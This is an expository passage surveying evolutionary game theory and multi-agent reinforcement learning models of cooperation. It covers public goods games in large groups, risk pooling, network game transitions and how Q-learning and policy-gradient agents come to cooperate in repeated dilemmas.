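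| 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Hawk-dove |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Harmony |

Predators smaller than about 0.58 evolve to become even smaller and keep stalking. Above that size, selection favors larger predators, because the catch grows faster with size than the disadvantages do. The game is a prisoner's dilemma until size reaches 1, where a carcass is exactly as much as one predator can eat. Larger predators leave scraps, and a chaser that fails to catch prey can live on them, so chasing becomes the better response to a stalker and the population starts to mix chasing and stalking. Once size reaches √2 (about 1.41), one carcass feeds two predators, and every predator chases.

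Leftovers remove the dilemma. The gain from stalking beside a chaser reaches 0.125 at size 1, then falls to 0 at 1.41, while the payoff from chasing together keeps rising. Leftovers are worth more to a predator whose partner hunts well, so the same change makes cooperation more valuable and exploiting it less worthwhile.

The payoff from chasing together also grows without bound in this example. Beyond size 1.41 it equals 0.44m, and size keeps increasing. This growth requires an endless supply of ever larger prey, which no real herd provides.

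Full cooperation is also more fragile here than the name "harmony game" suggests. At size 1.5 and above, stalking beside a chaser earns exactly as much as chasing does. If chasing cost 0.21m instead of 0.2m, stalking would keep a slight advantage against chasers, and large predators would still stalk about 4% of the time. Király and colleagues call the example arbitrary and note that other versions of their model don't always end in cooperative chasing. The example proves that evolution can reach full cooperation this way, but gives little idea of how often it would.

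### When behaviour changes the next game

Payoffs can change without any mutation if they depend on how agents behave. Quetti and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the share of cooperators directly determines the game. In speculative bubbles, for example, a shared expectation of profit can make selling before the others more attractive. In online communities, friendly behaviour can make further friendly behaviour more rewarding.

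If the gain from defecting rises steadily from −1 when nobody cooperates to 1 when everybody does, agents do better by cooperating while fewer than half of them cooperate and by defecting once more than half do. The population therefore settles with half its agents cooperating. Quetti and colleagues call this feedback self-limiting. They call it self-reinforcing when the gain instead falls from 1 to −1 as cooperation spreads. In that case, a population that starts with fewer than half its agents cooperating ends in defection, and one that starts with more than half ends in full cooperation. Self-limiting feedback can also make cooperation rise and fall in cycles if the payoffs respond only after a delay.

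Feedback can also work within each relationship. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, placed agents on a network where each one either helped all its k neighbours or helped none. When an agent died, its neighbours competed to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. If the game never changes, weak selection favours cooperation in such a network when

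b/c > k

Cooperators do better on a network than in a well-mixed population because their neighbours tend to be cooperators. But the requirement for cooperation is hard to meet in a dense network. In one French high school, students had 36 contacts on average, so the recipient of help would have to gain 36 times what the helper gave up.

Su and colleagues then let each pair move between two donation games with the same cost. After mutual cooperation, a pair plays a richer game with benefit b₁. After any other outcome, it plays a poorer game with benefit b₂. The condition becomes

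b₁ + (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/2 > kc

The right-hand side is what a cooperator gives up to help all its neighbours. The extra term on the left also grows with the number of neighbours, because each relationship can move to the richer game. If c = 1 and the two benefits differ by 1, the b₁ needed in a network like the high school's falls from 36 to 18.5. With 100 neighbours, it falls from 100 to 50.5.

The feedback works because a lasting defector loses access to the richer game, which reduces the gain from defecting even though no agent retaliates. A defector whose partner keeps cooperating receives b₂ per round, while two cooperators receive b₁ − c each. The gain from lasting defection is therefore c − (b₁ − b₂) per round, which is zero in these examples.

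Transitions between games make cooperation easier only if mutual cooperation leads to the richer game and one-sided defection leads to the poorer one. If these two transitions are reversed, the requirement with 100 neighbours rises to 150.5. The transition after mutual defection hardly matters.

How much the transitions help cooperation also depends on how agents copy each other. When an agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's, cooperation is never favoured in a fixed donation game on such a network. With transitions, it is favoured if b₁ − b₂ exceeds 2c. Mutual cooperation then gives a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator, so the agents are in effect playing a stag hunt.

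### How cooperation can loosen the ties that support it

In networks like these, cooperation depends on who meets whom, and that can evolve too. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) models a network in which each newborn agent forms a tie with its parent. The newborn also has one probability of forming a tie with each of its parent's contacts and another with each remaining agent. Each cooperator gives up 0.5 in payoff and provides a benefit of 2, split equally among its contacts.

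When random ties are rare, cooperation spreads because relatives tend to be connected and cooperators mostly help one another. But in a cooperative population almost any new contact is likely to be helpful, so agents who make more random ties do better. Selection increases random linking until cooperators no longer receive much more help than defectors, and cooperation collapses. The donation itself stays the same throughout, but random linking, which helps each agent collect benefits, destroys the pattern of contacts that made giving worthwhile.

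Akçay found that cooperation could survive if making and maintaining each tie reduced an agent's payoff, since agents then had less reason to seek out strangers. A larger benefit from cooperation can undo this protection by making new contacts more attractive. When each tie reduced payoffs by a moderate or large amount, cooperation therefore became more common and then less common as its benefit increased.

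The payoff agents give up for their ties can also cancel what they gain from cooperation. With a benefit of 2, a population that gave up 0.4 for its ties cooperated more than one that gave up nothing, but its average fitness was lower. When two connected cooperators produced an extra benefit that defectors couldn't share, cooperation survived even when agents gave up less for their ties. Average fitness also rose, though each agent ended up with very few contacts.

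## Does cooperation survive in ever larger groups?

A group of any size can keep cooperating if its members expect to stay together long enough, and the time required hardly increases once the group is large. Forming such a group is harder, because a single defector may be enough to end cooperation. Large groups can also make their members richer by spreading risk, though each new member adds less than the one before.

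### The public goods game

The standard model of cooperation in groups is the public goods game. Each of N members may contribute 1 to a common pot. The total then grows by a factor of r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and all members share it equally, including those who gave nothing.

If k members contribute, each member receives rk/N. One more contribution raises that share by r/N, so contributing changes the contributor's own payoff by

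r/N − 1

This is negative whenever N is larger than r. With r = 3, each member earns 2 if everyone contributes, the same as two cooperators in the running example. But a contributor would earn 0.25 more by defecting in a group of four, 0.7 more in a group of ten and 0.97 more in a group of a hundred. This gain never exceeds 1, the size of the contribution, so the temptation to defect levels off as groups grow.

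Now suppose that the group plays repeatedly with continuation probability δ, and that all members contribute until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again. A member who always contributes expects (r − 1)/(1 − δ). A member who holds back gets a share of the others' contributions once, worth r(N − 1)/N, and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when (r − 1)/(1 − δ) is no smaller than r(N − 1)/N, or

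δ ≥ (N − r)/(r(N − 1))

With r = 3, the threshold is 0.11 for a group of four, 0.26 for ten and 0.327 for a hundred. As N grows, the threshold approaches 1/r, here one third, without exceeding it, because a defector in a very large group saves nearly 1 in the first round and loses r − 1 in every later one, regardless of group size. This limit is the same as c/b in the donation game, with c = 1 and b = r.

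The threshold rises with N only because r stays fixed, so that more members share the same return. Some goods, such as published information, don't get used up in this way, because each member can use all of them. Suppose every contribution is worth 0.3 to each member, however many there are. Cooperation then needs a δ of 0.26 in a group of ten, but only 0.02 in a group of a hundred. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, point out that the threshold also falls as the number of firms rises in some standard models of competing firms, so theory gives no general rule for how group size affects it.

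### Why such groups rarely form

Suppose groups of ten form at random from a population in which half the agents reciprocate in the way just described and the rest always defect. A group keeps contributing only if all ten members reciprocate. The chance that a reciprocator's nine partners all do is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%, so in nearly every group reciprocators contribute once, lose by it and stop.

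Reciprocating earns more than defecting if

x^(N−1) × (r − 1)δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − r/N

The left side is the chance of meeting only reciprocators, multiplied by what full cooperation brings after the first round. The right side is the net loss from the first contribution. The table uses r = 3 and δ = 0.9.

| Group size | δ needed to hold together | Chance that all partners reciprocate if half the population does | Share of reciprocators needed to spread |
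|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.33 | Practically zero | 97% |

In the two-player game, the last figure was 5.6%. Longer relationships were very effective for pairs but don't help larger groups much. Raising δ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.5% for pairs, but only to 53% for groups of ten and 95% for groups of a hundred.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. Reciprocators can spread more easily if they tolerate a few defectors. If those in groups of ten continue as long as at least eight members contributed in the last round, they can spread from a share of 49% instead of 70%. But a defector in a group with eight reciprocators then gets its share of the pot every round, so defectors settle at about 19% of the population instead of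 disappearing. If reciprocators require only six contributors, they do worse than defectors whatever their share.

Another remedy is to let members vary how much they contribute instead of giving all or nothing. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* finds that reciprocators who adjust their contributions by degrees can take over from a much wider range of starting shares of the population. Reciprocity can still realistically get started among unconditional defectors only when the return on contributions is close to the highest the game allows.

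### Groups of relatives

Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, later found a more promising route to cooperation in large groups. Members of natural groups are often related, so a rare reciprocator has other reciprocators around it more often than chance would predict. Boyd's earlier models had suggested that this advantage fades quickly as groups grow, but they drew each member separately, with a fixed relatedness to the others. In a real population, relatives come in clusters, so if one other member of the group shares a reciprocator's ancestry, more of them probably do.

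In Schonmann and Boyd's model, individuals live in large groups and occasionally migrate, and reciprocators continue as long as a fraction θ of their group contributes. Their equations imply that the chance of a rare reciprocator finding itself in a group that reaches θ is

(1 − θ)^(1/R − 1)

where R is the average relatedness within groups. With R = 0.1, the chance is 13% if a fifth of the group must contribute, 0.2% if half must and one in a billion if nine tenths must. Group size doesn't appear in the formula. If each of the others instead had a separate 10% chance of being a reciprocator, a group of 1,000 would practically never reach a fifth.

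A 13% chance can be enough when a successful group goes on cooperating for many rounds. Schonmann and Boyd conclude that reciprocity can invade with modest relatedness if it requires only a small fraction of members to contribute, but needs high relatedness if it requires nearly everybody to. Crowding reduces the benefit, because the offspring of a successful group compete with one another for room in it. Requiring only a small fraction also works only if those few contributors can produce a net gain for themselves, which many large projects don't allow. In the public goods game above, contributors gain only if more than a third (1/r) of the group contributes, and with R = 0.1 a rare reciprocator has less than a 3% chance of being in such a group.

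### One group or many

The effect of group size also depends on how many agents are outside the group. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) studied endless public goods games in which players could use any strategy based on a limited number of past rounds. As groups grew, cooperative strategies that could resist every possible mutant became rarer relative to defecting strategies that could.

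Cooperation was least likely to survive when the whole population played in a single group. All members receive the same share of the pot, so in any round a defector earns exactly 1 more than each contributor. If the contributors retaliate by stopping, they lose as much from the smaller pot as the defector does, so retaliation can keep the defector from getting further ahead but can't put it behind them. When there are many groups, a defector that ruins its own group earns less than agents in groups that still cooperate, and copying then favors those agents over the defector.

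Stewart and Plotkin found that only strategies resembling tit for tat could hold off invaders in the single-group case, and mistakes make cooperation between such strategies unstable. For a group of any fixed size, however, some cooperative strategies resist all invaders if the population is large enough. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar contrast with language-model agents who must jointly avert a loss: imitation within one group favoured the smallest contributor, while imitation across a larger mixed population favoured agents who paid exactly their fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. (Other experiments, such as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, involve far more agents.)

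Memory helps cooperation most in small groups. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of ten agents in which the number of rounds an agent remembered could evolve. A contribution of 1 produced 1.2, split equally among everyone in the game, so contributing lowered the giver's payoff by 0.4 in a pair and by 0.88 in a group of ten. When the agents played in pairs, memories lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defection stayed more common than cooperation.

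Longer memory helped by making retaliation against rare defectors more effective. It increased the number of cooperative strategies that could resist invasion, so populations evolved them more often, though none was better than the best short-memory strategies. As in the two-player game, populations could still drift from these cooperative strategies to less robust ones, and so kept moving between cooperation and defection. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* finds that the success of strategies like generosity and extortion depends critically on group size.

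### What people do in larger groups

People tend to cooperate less in larger groups even when the incentives are the same. In Martinez-Martinez and Normann's experiment, participants played in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Payoffs depended on the fraction of the other members who cooperated, so the gain from defecting alone and the loss from cooperating alone were the same at every group size. The δ needed for cooperation was therefore the same too. Participants could change their choice at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

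Cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty: players can't be sure what the others will do, even when cooperation would be an equilibrium. Cooperating is riskier with more partners, and random groups of reciprocators face the same obstacle.

They also let some participants choose any level of cooperation between none and full, and this strongly reduced cooperation. The intermediate options seemed to lead to escalating conflict. Models of gradually rising investment would suggest that such options help cooperation, since players can start with small amounts and risk little.

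Larger groups cooperated more in some other experiments. Martinez-Martinez and Normann's review includes one by Diederich and colleagues, who divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and colleagues compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when each contribution was worth little to each member, and less when it was worth more. Most of these games had a fixed number of rounds, so they don't test the threshold for δ, but their results rule out a law that bigger groups always cooperate less.

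### When one relationship affects another

A member of a public goods game can't stop helping a defector without also hurting everybody else. One way round this is to add relationships in which members can respond to individuals. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round every participant also played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours on a circle. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them.

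One relationship can also interfere with another by accident. Suppose Bob is playing tit for tat with both Alice and Charlie. Charlie defects, and Bob then meets Alice, who has always cooperated. If Bob confuses the two, or is still annoyed, he may defect against Alice. She retaliates and may defect against her other partners too.

In *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) call this crosstalk. In their model, with probability γ, a player responds to its current partner as if that partner were the last one it played. If everyone else plays tit for tat, a single unconditional defector eventually makes the entire population defect, for any population size and any γ above zero. Crosstalk can spread one act of defection through the whole network, whereas an ordinary mistake harms only the pair in which it happens.

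Forgiveness stops defection from spreading. Reiter and colleagues placed one defector among 15 players who forgave a third of defections, with b = 3 and c = 1. When every player met every other, the forgiving players earned more than the defector as long as γ was below 0.41. On a circle, where each player had only two partners, the limit rose to 0.85. With fewer partners, a player's last partner is more often also the current one, in which case confusing the two makes no difference.

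Crosstalk also brings defectors help they haven't earned. By Reiter and colleagues' equations, without crosstalk the defector in the fully connected group gets help in a third of its meetings. At γ = 0.41 it gets help in about 58%, because players often respond to it as they would to the cooperator they met before. For one defector in a very large group where everyone meets everyone, the condition for cooperators to stay ahead becomes

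(1 − γ)(1 − q) > c/b

where q is the chance of forgiving a defection. Without crosstalk, this is the earlier limit on forgiveness, q below 1 − c/b. With q = 1/3, players can tolerate a γ of up to 0.5 however large the group is. Size alone therefore doesn't defeat forgiving reciprocators in this model. It would do so if agents confused their partners more often as they acquired more of them, but Reiter and colleagues kept γ the same at every number of partners and leave that possibility to future work.

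When strategies could evolve, crosstalk made cooperation rarer. With 16 players, a benefit ten times the cost and γ = 0.5, forgiving strategies evolved on a circle and on a square grid, but not when every player met every other player. Crosstalk also made extortion stable in large populations, where it normally fails.

### Pooling risky gains

Large groups have an advantage that the public goods game leaves out: they can spread risk. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, consider agents whose wealth grows by a random percentage in each period. The wealth could be money, or the biomass of a colony of cells. Over a short time dt, an agent's wealth x changes by

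dx = x(μ dt + σ dW)

where μ is the average growth rate, σ measures the size of the fluctuations, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt.

Fluctuations slow growth even when gains and losses are equally large. An agent that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up with 75% of what it had. When wealth changes by a small fraction ε, its logarithm rises by about ε − ε²/2. The average of ε is μ dt and the average of ε² is σ² dt, so fluctuations reduce a lone agent's long-run growth rate from μ to μ − σ²/2.

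Now let N agents with independent luck pool their wealth after every period and divide it equally. Each agent's shock becomes the average of N separate shocks, and the variance falls from σ² to σ²/N. Its long-run growth rate is then

μ − σ²/(2N)

The table gives the results for μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2 per year, with each agent starting from 1.

| Agents in the pool | Long-run growth per year | Typical wealth per agent after 100 years |
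|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20 |
| 2 | 4% | 55 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 122 |
| 100 | 4.98% | 145 |
| Limit | 5% | 148 |

Wealth grows without bound in this model, even for a lone agent. Pooling adds at most 2 percentage points to the growth rate, and the first partner provides half of that. A pool of ten gets ever further ahead of a lone agent because the difference compounds, but no pool can grow faster than 5%.

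The ceiling is lower if agents tend to have good and bad years together. If their shocks have a correlation of ρ, growth can't exceed μ − ρσ²/2, which is 4% in the example when ρ is 0.5. Unequal holdings also reduce the benefit of sharing. In *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion*, Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2019) model agents who share through a network, where the well-connected ones end up richer. Everyone still grows faster than they would alone. But by their formula, if one agent in ten held half the wealth and the others split the rest equally, growth would be about 4.4% instead of 4.8%, because the group would depend heavily on one agent's luck.

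In Peters and Adamou's model, sharing uses up no resources, an assumption that matters most for large groups. If running the pool lowered everyone's growth rate by 0.02 percentage points per member, a group of ten would grow fastest, and each additional member would slow its growth.

Members of the group also can't defect, because Peters and Adamou imagine a mutation that "hard-wires cooperation", for example by making cells share a membrane. If agents could choose, each would have a reason not to contribute. Suppose ten agents have 100 each and one keeps its own wealth out of the pool but still takes a share. The pool of 900 gives everyone 90, so the defector ends up with 190 instead of 100. Peters and Adamou show why a group that shares outgrows agents that don't, which explains where the benefit of cooperation could come from, but they don't show that sharing would survive among agents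 able to take without giving.

### A temporary rise in growing populations

*Evolutionary game theory in growing populations* (Melbinger, Cremer and Frey, 2010) does allow defectors. It models populations that grow faster when more of their members cooperate. Its example is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another bacterium that shares iron-capturing molecules with its neighbours. Cells that don't make the molecules save energy, so they tend to reproduce faster than the cells in the same population that do.

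In the main simulations by Melbinger and colleagues, half the cells cooperated at the start. A population of only cooperators could reproduce 11 times as fast as one of only defectors and reach 1,100 cells instead of 100. When they ran 10,000 populations that each began with about four cells, the share of cooperators among all their cells combined rose at first, whereas the replicator equation predicts that it falls from the beginning.

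The reason is that very small populations differ a lot by chance. Suppose one population of four cells has three cooperators and another has one. The first grows to 40 cells, of which 70% cooperate, and the second to 10, of which 20% cooperate. The share of cooperators has fallen in each population, but overall it has risen from 50% to 60% (30 of 50 cells), because the more cooperative population grew more.

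The rise in cooperation ends when growth slows, because populations near their maximum size can no longer outgrow one another by much, while defectors keep gaining ground within each population. In the deterministic version of the model, cooperators eventually die out, and a population that had grown well past 100 cells with their help shrinks back to 100.

A rise occurs at all only if selection is weak and the starting populations are small. For larger starting sizes, the approximate condition is

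sN₀ < p/(1 + px₀)

where s is the strength of selection, N₀ the starting size, x₀ the starting share of cooperators and p the effect of cooperation on growth. With the values in the simulations (s = 0.05, p = 10 and x₀ = 0.5), a population must start with fewer than about 33 cells. Larger ones are too alike for chance differences to outweigh the defectors' advantage.

Some bacteria repeatedly grow into dense colonies and then disperse to found new ones. Melbinger and colleagues suggest that a temporary rise in cooperation may be enough for it to survive in such a life cycle. Each colony would have to disperse before the defectors recovered their losses, and the new colonies would have to start small.

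## Do agents that learn by trial and error come to cooperate?

Agents that learn only from their own rewards often end up defecting, even in repeated games where both players would earn more by cooperating. They can learn to cooperate if they remember the last round, explore little and start with suitable expectations. Changing partners between learning steps can also lead a whole population to cooperate where fixed pairs would defect.

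### How the agents learn

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation. The number estimates the total reward that will follow, counting each round's reward δ times as much as the previous round's (δ is now the discount factor). After every move the agent updates one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate)

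The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and the agent's estimate for defecting is 10. It defects, receives 3 and arrives in a situation where its highest estimate for any action is also 10. This experience gives a value of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 10 to 12, to 10.2.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so most Q-learners explore. Some choose at random in a small share ε of rounds. Others choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimate and τ is the exploration temperature. They nearly always take the action with the highest estimate when the temperature is low and choose almost at random when it is high.

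Policy-gradient learners adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. They calculate, or estimate from sample games, how slightly raising each probability would affect their total reward, and then change the probabilities in the direction that increases it.

### The link to evolution

The mathematical link between learning and evolution is easiest to see in a rule called Cross learning. Let x be an agent's probability of cooperating. If the agent cooperates and receives a reward r, x rises by θr(1 − x), where θ is a small step size. If it defects and receives r, x falls by θrx. (Rewards can't be negative under this rule, so add 1 to every payoff in the donation game.) With f_C and f_D as the average rewards for cooperating and defecting, the average change per round is

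x × θf_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) × θf_D x = θx(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, although the learner does not imitate anyone. The factor x(1 − x) appears because a learner can reinforce an action only when it takes that action. In a single meeting, f_C − f_D is −c, so the learner's probability of cooperating declines exactly as the share of cooperators does under imitation.

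Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established this link in 1997. As Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, recount, Karl Tuyls and colleagues showed in 2003 that Q-learning corresponds to replicator dynamics with mutation. For a Q-learner with temperature τ, whose estimates both move towards the average rewards at rate α, the equation is

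dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[(f_C − f_D)/τ − ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first term in the brackets favours the action that earns more. The logarithm comes from exploration and pulls x towards one half. Close to 0 or 1 it outweighs the first term, so the learner never settles on a single action. In the single-meeting donation game the two terms balance at

x = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ))

| Temperature τ (with c = 1) | Long-run cooperation |
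|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 45% |

As with copying, the level of cooperation does not depend on the benefit b. These learners cooperate only because they explore, and their cooperation rate does not exceed 50% at any temperature. If selection also acted on the temperature, it would favor lower temperatures in this game, because an agent that explores less helps less often and still receives as much help.

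In other games, selection can favour more or less exploration. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) analysed public goods games in which Q-learners also reproduced. Selection raised the exploration temperature, lowered it or held it at an intermediate level, depending on how the reward grew with the number of contributors.

Their simulations also show how far learners can depart from the average equation. In one game with five agents, a contributor gave up 1, and every member, including the contributor, received 0.9. An agent therefore earned 0.1 more by defecting, and at a temperature of 0.5 the formula predicts 45% cooperation. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the agents were contributing about 85% of the time after 500 rounds. Mintz and Fu point out that an agent's payoff depended mostly on what the others did.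 A fast learner's estimates reflect mainly its latest rewards, so it can easily mistake a reward from the others' contributions for a result of its own.

### Why repetition often isn't enough

In a repeated game, a learner without memory can't reciprocate, because it can't respond to what its partner did. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier theoretical work that found no equilibrium in which such Q-learners estimate a higher value for cooperating than for defecting. In some games the two estimates can end up equal, which produces partial cooperation without the threat of retaliation.

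Memory makes reciprocity possible, but a learner gains from cooperating only if its partner already reciprocates. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after receiving help and q after a defection. One more act of help then costs c and brings back δb(p − q) in the next round, so it pays if

p − q > c/(δb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the partner's two probabilities must differ by more than 0.37. If p and q start at random values between 0 and 1, about one partner in five responds that strongly, and both agents do in only about one pair in 25.

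So in most pairs, at least one agent initially gains by helping less. Helping less may also make that agent less responsive, and then its partner loses the incentive to help. An independent learner doesn't account for this because it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, tested whether policy-gradient learners in fixed pairs would come to cooperate. The agents started with random strategies that responded to the last round, and they used Axelrod's payoffs, in which mutual cooperation earns 3 and mutual defection earns 1. Matches lasted 10,000 rounds on average, which left plenty of time for retaliation to work. A few pairs learned to cooperate fully, but the average payoff ended only slightly above 1.

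That game did have cooperative equilibria. For Q-learners that remember one round, Bertrand and colleagues list three strategies that are stable against themselves: always defecting, never forgiving a defection, and win-stay lose-shift. Tit for tat is not stable because, after a single defection, a player would earn more by ending the cycle of retaliation than by continuing it. Always defecting is stable at every discount factor, but the cooperative strategies are stable only when the discount factor is high enough. The equilibrium a pair reaches depends on its starting point and on the details of the learning rule.

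Learning to cooperate is even harder when no single move counts as cooperation. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced "sequential social dilemmas", in which deep-learning agents act in a simulated world over many steps. Barfuss (2024) explains in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* that agents in such environments must learn from scratch how to carry out a cooperative strategy. An agent may fail to cooperate because it has learned that defecting earns more reward, or because it never learned how to cooperate.

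### Learning against a copy of oneself

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to constant cooperation. Their agents remember one round and learn by self-play, which means that both players use the same table of estimates. The discount factor must satisfy

δ > c/(b − c)

in the donation game. The reason is that win-stay lose-shift answers a defection with one round of mutual defection. A defector gains c now and loses b − c in the next round. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be above 0.5, compared with 1/3 when punishment lasts forever.

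The initial estimates must also be optimistic, meaning higher than the actual return from constant defection. For example, suppose that δ = 0.9 and both players have just defected. In the table, the estimates after mutual defection are 5 for cooperating and 8 for defecting. After mutual cooperation, they are 12 for cooperating and 15 for defecting. Without exploration, learning then goes through three stages.

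| What both agents do | Estimate that drives the change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Defect every round | Defecting after mutual defection, falling from 8 towards 0 | It drops below 5, so they try cooperating |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Defecting after mutual cooperation, falling from 15 towards 9.5 | It drops below 12, so they keep cooperating |
| Cooperate every round | Cooperating after mutual cooperation, rising from 12 towards 20 | Nothing changes any more |

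The outcome depends on the agents' starting estimates. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had been 9 instead of 12, the agents would have stayed in the second stage, cooperating only every other round. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, agents also failed to reach win-stay lose-shift when their starting estimates broke any one of the conditions.

Self-play removes much of the dilemma. Two agents with the same table and no exploration always make the same move, so they are in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and neither ever earns 3 by defecting against a cooperator.

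When agents explore, one sometimes defects while the other cooperates. The proof shows that if exploration and the learning rate are low enough, the agents then reach, with high probability, either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating pattern of the second stage. In the simulations, no runs reached cooperation when agents took the action with the lower estimate 20% of the time. Lower exploration and smaller learning rates made cooperation more likely.

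Bertrand and colleagues found the same path in a small neural network that played against itself. They first trained it against a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then gradually reduced its exploration. The network reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 steps. They describe self-play as crucial to their proof, but they also cite simulations in which Q-learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time.

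### Two separate learners

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied pairs of agents that each keep their own table of estimates and never stop exploring. Such a pair doesn't settle permanently, because a run of unusual experiences can reverse the order of two estimates and so change an agent's strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore asked how much of the time a pair cooperates.

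Their answer depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave, and they measure this by the smallest gap between the estimates for the better and the worse action. When both agents always defect, a single act of help loses c. When both play win-stay lose-shift, a single defection gains c now and loses δ(b − c) later, a net loss of δ(b − c) − c. Cooperation is harder to leave if this second loss is larger, which requires δ(b − c) > 2c. When agents choose at random in a share ε of rounds, the condition becomes

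δ > 2c/((1 − ε)(b − c − bε))

With b = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 1 without exploration and larger with it, so the formula predicts that cooperation won't dominate at any discount factor. With b = 5 and ε = 0.1, it predicts that cooperation will dominate when δ is above about 0.63. Win-stay lose-shift is already an equilibrium at a much lower δ, so a pair can have a cooperative equilibrium and still spend little time in it.

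Meylahn and Schäfer compared their formula with simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each lasting 200 million rounds. The formula was very good at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most of the rounds, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but much worse at predicting whether mutual cooperation would, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7. Near the boundary and beyond it, in many rounds one agent helped while the other defected, and the two agents shared these roles about equally.

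Chance helps agents cooperate, because without it a pair that had learned to defect would keep defecting. Barfuss and colleagues report that learners with random fluctuations cooperate considerably more than the averaged learning equations predict. The learning rate affects the size of these fluctuations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that two Q-learners reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor.

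### Changing partners

Policy-gradient learners that defect in fixed pairs can learn to cooperate when they change partners. McAvoy and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,000 agents, pairing them at random before each learning step. The average payoff first fell, as it had in the fixed pairs, but then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. In a version of the game where taking turns earns more than mutual cooperation, large populations learned to take turns.

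Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, found the same pattern with 50 agents in four different games. One was a donation game with two levels of help, where the smaller produced the larger net gain for the pair. The population settled on the smaller level, so learning increased cooperation only up to the level with the largest net gain. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, populations of about ten agents were large enough to recover from defection fairly consistently.

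Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to the variety of strategies that each agent meets. In a fixed pair, two agents that have learned to defect never experience anything better with each other. In a population, some agents happen to keep cooperating after a defection, so others can learn to cooperate again.

This works only if the starting strategies are varied enough. When Merrill and McAvoy used neural networks, populations reliably learned to cooperate if most initial probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but often failed if the probabilities were spread evenly, because few agents then behaved in distinctive ways. Differences in how fast agents learn may also matter. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), these differences can determine whether a population ends in unconditional defection or in nearly optimal cooperation.

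Earlier studies found that random partners lead Q-learners to defect. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the cause may have been Q-learning itself, too little training or having partners meet only once. Meeting only once would be enough to cause defection, because defecting then earns more against every partner. In the newer experiments, agents change partners between learning steps but still play a long repeated game with each one. The long games make reciprocity worthwhile, and meeting new partners gives agents a chance to discover it.

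### When cooperation improves the environment

Cooperation is easier to learn if it leads to better conditions in later rounds. Geng and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners on a grid, where each pair of neighbours moved between a rich and a poor donation game. Helping lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 in both games and raised the neighbour's by 5 in the rich game and 1.2 in the poor one. The next game was rich with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation and 0.3 after any defection.

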